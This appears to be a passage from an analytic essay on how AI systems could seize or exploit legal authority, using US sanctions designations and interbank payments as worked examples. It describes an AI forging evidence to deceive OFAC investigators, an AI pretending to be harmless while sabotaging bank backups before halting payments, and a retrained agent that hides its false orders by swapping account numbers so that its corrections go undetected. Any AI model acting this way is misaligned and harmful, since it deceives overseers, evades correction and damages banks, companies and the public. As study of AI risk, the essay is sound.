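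An AI could also use a ruler's authority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people could use AI to seize control of a country before an AI could seize it for itself, mainly because a takeover is easier when the AI helps willing people who are already powerful.

A President can already order an asset freeze alone, but needs staff to investigate targets, write the case files and answer lawsuits. Some of them may object, as Treasury official David Lebryk reportedly did when other officials wanted to stop certified Treasury payments. If an AI could do the staff's work, a President could sanction the foreign funders of political opponents, for example, with fewer people who could refuse to help. Banks would have to comply unless a court blocked the orders.

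In this case the AI does the work under the President's authority. Repudiation fails because the President, who could withdraw the orders, wants them. Courts or Congress could still stop the President, but not easily. A later President could reverse the orders, though by then some of the targets might be bankrupt.

People who use an AI this way may lose control of it. Tom Davidson and his co-authors warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power. A commenter on their article adds that the group would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to control it, which would make it much easier for the AI to seize power for itself. This risk gives a would-be ruler good reason to hesitate, but it may not deter someone who expects to lose power anyway.

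### Deceived and captured officials

An AI without a willing ruler could try to influence the officials who make designations. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists ways an AI might get people to work for it, including payment, promises, persuasion, threats and blackmail. He also mentions lobbying and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it is supposed to regulate.

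Deceiving OFAC may be easier than any of these. Because OFAC accepts newspaper reports as evidence, an AI could invent links between a shipping company and Iran, plant them in several news sites and company registers, and wait for an investigator to find them. If OFAC then designated the company, every American bank would be legally required to obey the designation until OFAC or a court removed it.

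The AI wouldn't need access to any payment system. The officials would provide the authority, without knowing whom they were helping.

Such a listing is much harder to repudiate than a false entry in a data file, because OFAC believes its decision is right. The company can petition for removal and then sue, but Nabizada's case shows that this can take years and leave secret evidence unchallenged, so a judge might never learn that an AI had invented the evidence.

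Liability doesn't help much either. Prosecutors can charge an official who took a bribe, but one who was fooled by a forgery has usually committed no crime. The general law that lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions doesn't provide money damages, so the company could win its case and still not recover its losses.

The best protection against forged evidence is that several agencies normally review a file before OFAC acts. A forger who fooled one investigator might not fool intelligence officials with their own sources in the same port. But this review protects less if every agency uses the same AI model to summarize the evidence, because they could then all make the same mistakes.

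### Authority delegated to the AI

Governments can also give an AI authority openly. Hohfeld described an agent as someone who receives legal powers from another person, such as the power to sell that person's house. American sanctions already depend on this kind of delegation.

If the Treasury let an AI add companies to the SDN List whenever it found that blocked persons owned at least half of them, the change would be modest, since the 50 Percent Rule already blocks such companies. The Treasury might next let the AI decide who had given a blocked person material help, which requires much more judgment.

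Courts might object if no official made the final decision. The Treasury could try to satisfy them by having an official sign each file, but a signature doesn't prove that anyone checked the work. If the AI produced 450 files in a week, an official who spent five minutes on each would need 37.5 hours, and would almost certainly miss a forged document or a mix-up between two people with the same name.

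Scholars disagree about whether people would accept such decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people recognize authority when decisions appear to have reasons, identifiable authors and someone accountable for them. On this view, an AI that can't explain itself will seem arbitrary even when it is right. But *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox", in which people trust an AI most in fields too complex for them to check its decisions.

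An AI that imposed sanctions might not need much public acceptance at first. Banks already freeze property without seeing the evidence behind a sanction, so they might continue even if the AI explained its decisions poorly. Foreign governments would be freer than banks to object.

If the delegation were revocable, the Treasury could take the power back, remove names from the list and order banks to release the money. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that authority based on an AI's apparent neutrality and efficiency is brittle, and that ordinary administrative and legal procedures can't repair the harm when an automated system fails. This is too strong for sanctions, because a bank can release a frozen deposit in minutes, though it is more accurate for a business that closed because it couldn't pay its staff.

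Revoking the delegation is also harder if the office can no longer do the work itself. OFAC had trouble filling its posts even before it could use AI to write files. If it replaced its investigators with an AI that later proved unreliable, it might have to keep using the AI while it hired and trained new investigators, even though the Treasury would still have the legal power to withdraw the delegation.

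### Harm before anyone responds

Repudiation, reversal and liability all take time, and an AI could plan to exploit the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a plan in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the book, his scenario has four stages. Researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of the work of improving itself and gains abilities far beyond those of the rest of civilization combined. Next it prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, and finally it acts openly.

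In the payment system, the secret stage could last for months. An AI that handled payments reliably might gain access to more banks, learn how they restore their systems, and damage their backups before it stopped any payments. Once it stopped them, the correspondents might have no working system to switch to, and then they could not send the assumed $500 million a day from the third day.

The same guide reports an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. With the five correspondents, for example, a much cleverer AI might take control of the two banks more quickly, but the other three could still take the business. To stop them, it would need access to them or some hold over the people who ran them.

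Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic accounts of the danger rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily, by many different paths. Without that assumption, the AI faces harder choices. Blocking a foreign bank, for example, might reveal access that the AI needed later for something more valuable, so it might decide not to interfere.

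Carlsmith doesn't find this completely reassuring. In the 2022 report, he uses "correction" to mean noticing and preventing an AI's unauthorized attempts to gain power. He thinks correction may well be enough to avert catastrophe, and that a serious incident could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. But correction could fail if AI abilities grow too quickly, if a dangerous AI behaves well until it expects to succeed, or if companies keep using risky systems because their competitors do. In May 2022, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10 percent.

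Carlsmith also warns that a correction may change an AI's behavior without changing its aims. For example, a bank might notice that its total no longer matched the Federal Reserve's, discover that its payment agent was creating false orders, and retrain the agent with a penalty for every mismatch. The agent could learn to stop creating false orders, or to change the payee's account number on genuine orders, which leaves the totals the same. The bank would see fewer mismatches in both cases.

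Even a large theft or a week without payments would fall far short of the catastrophe Carlsmith has in mind. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which restates his argument, lists as separate claims that some AI systems will seek power over people, that this will lead to the full disempowerment of humanity, and that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. It notes that critics can accept that some kinds of disempowerment will happen but doubt that the worst kind will. On concentrated power, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people will fail to correct it.

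For payments, part of that explanation could be that the damage is hard to undo. Even if people repudiate an AI's orders and return much of the money, they can't revive a company that failed while it waited. Courts can't recognize an AI as owning property, so victims would have to sue the companies that built or used it, and those companies might be unable to pay for losses across the banking system.

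Governments might also tolerate some interference. Carlsmith considers cases in which people can't remove an AI's power, or won't accept the consequences of removing it, and end up sharing power with it. Suppose the Federal Reserve could remove the AI from Fedwire only by closing the system for several days. Fedwire carries more than $4.7 trillion a day, and the foreign bank's $1 billion is about 0.02 percent of that. Officials might reasonably leave the AI in place while they built a replacement, and tell banks to stop sending the foreign bank's payments so that the AI didn't disrupt anyone else's.

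The banks would then be following the government's instructions, so the AI would benefit from legal authority it did not hold. The government could withdraw the instructions at any time, but the foreign bank's payments would stay blocked until the replacement was ready.
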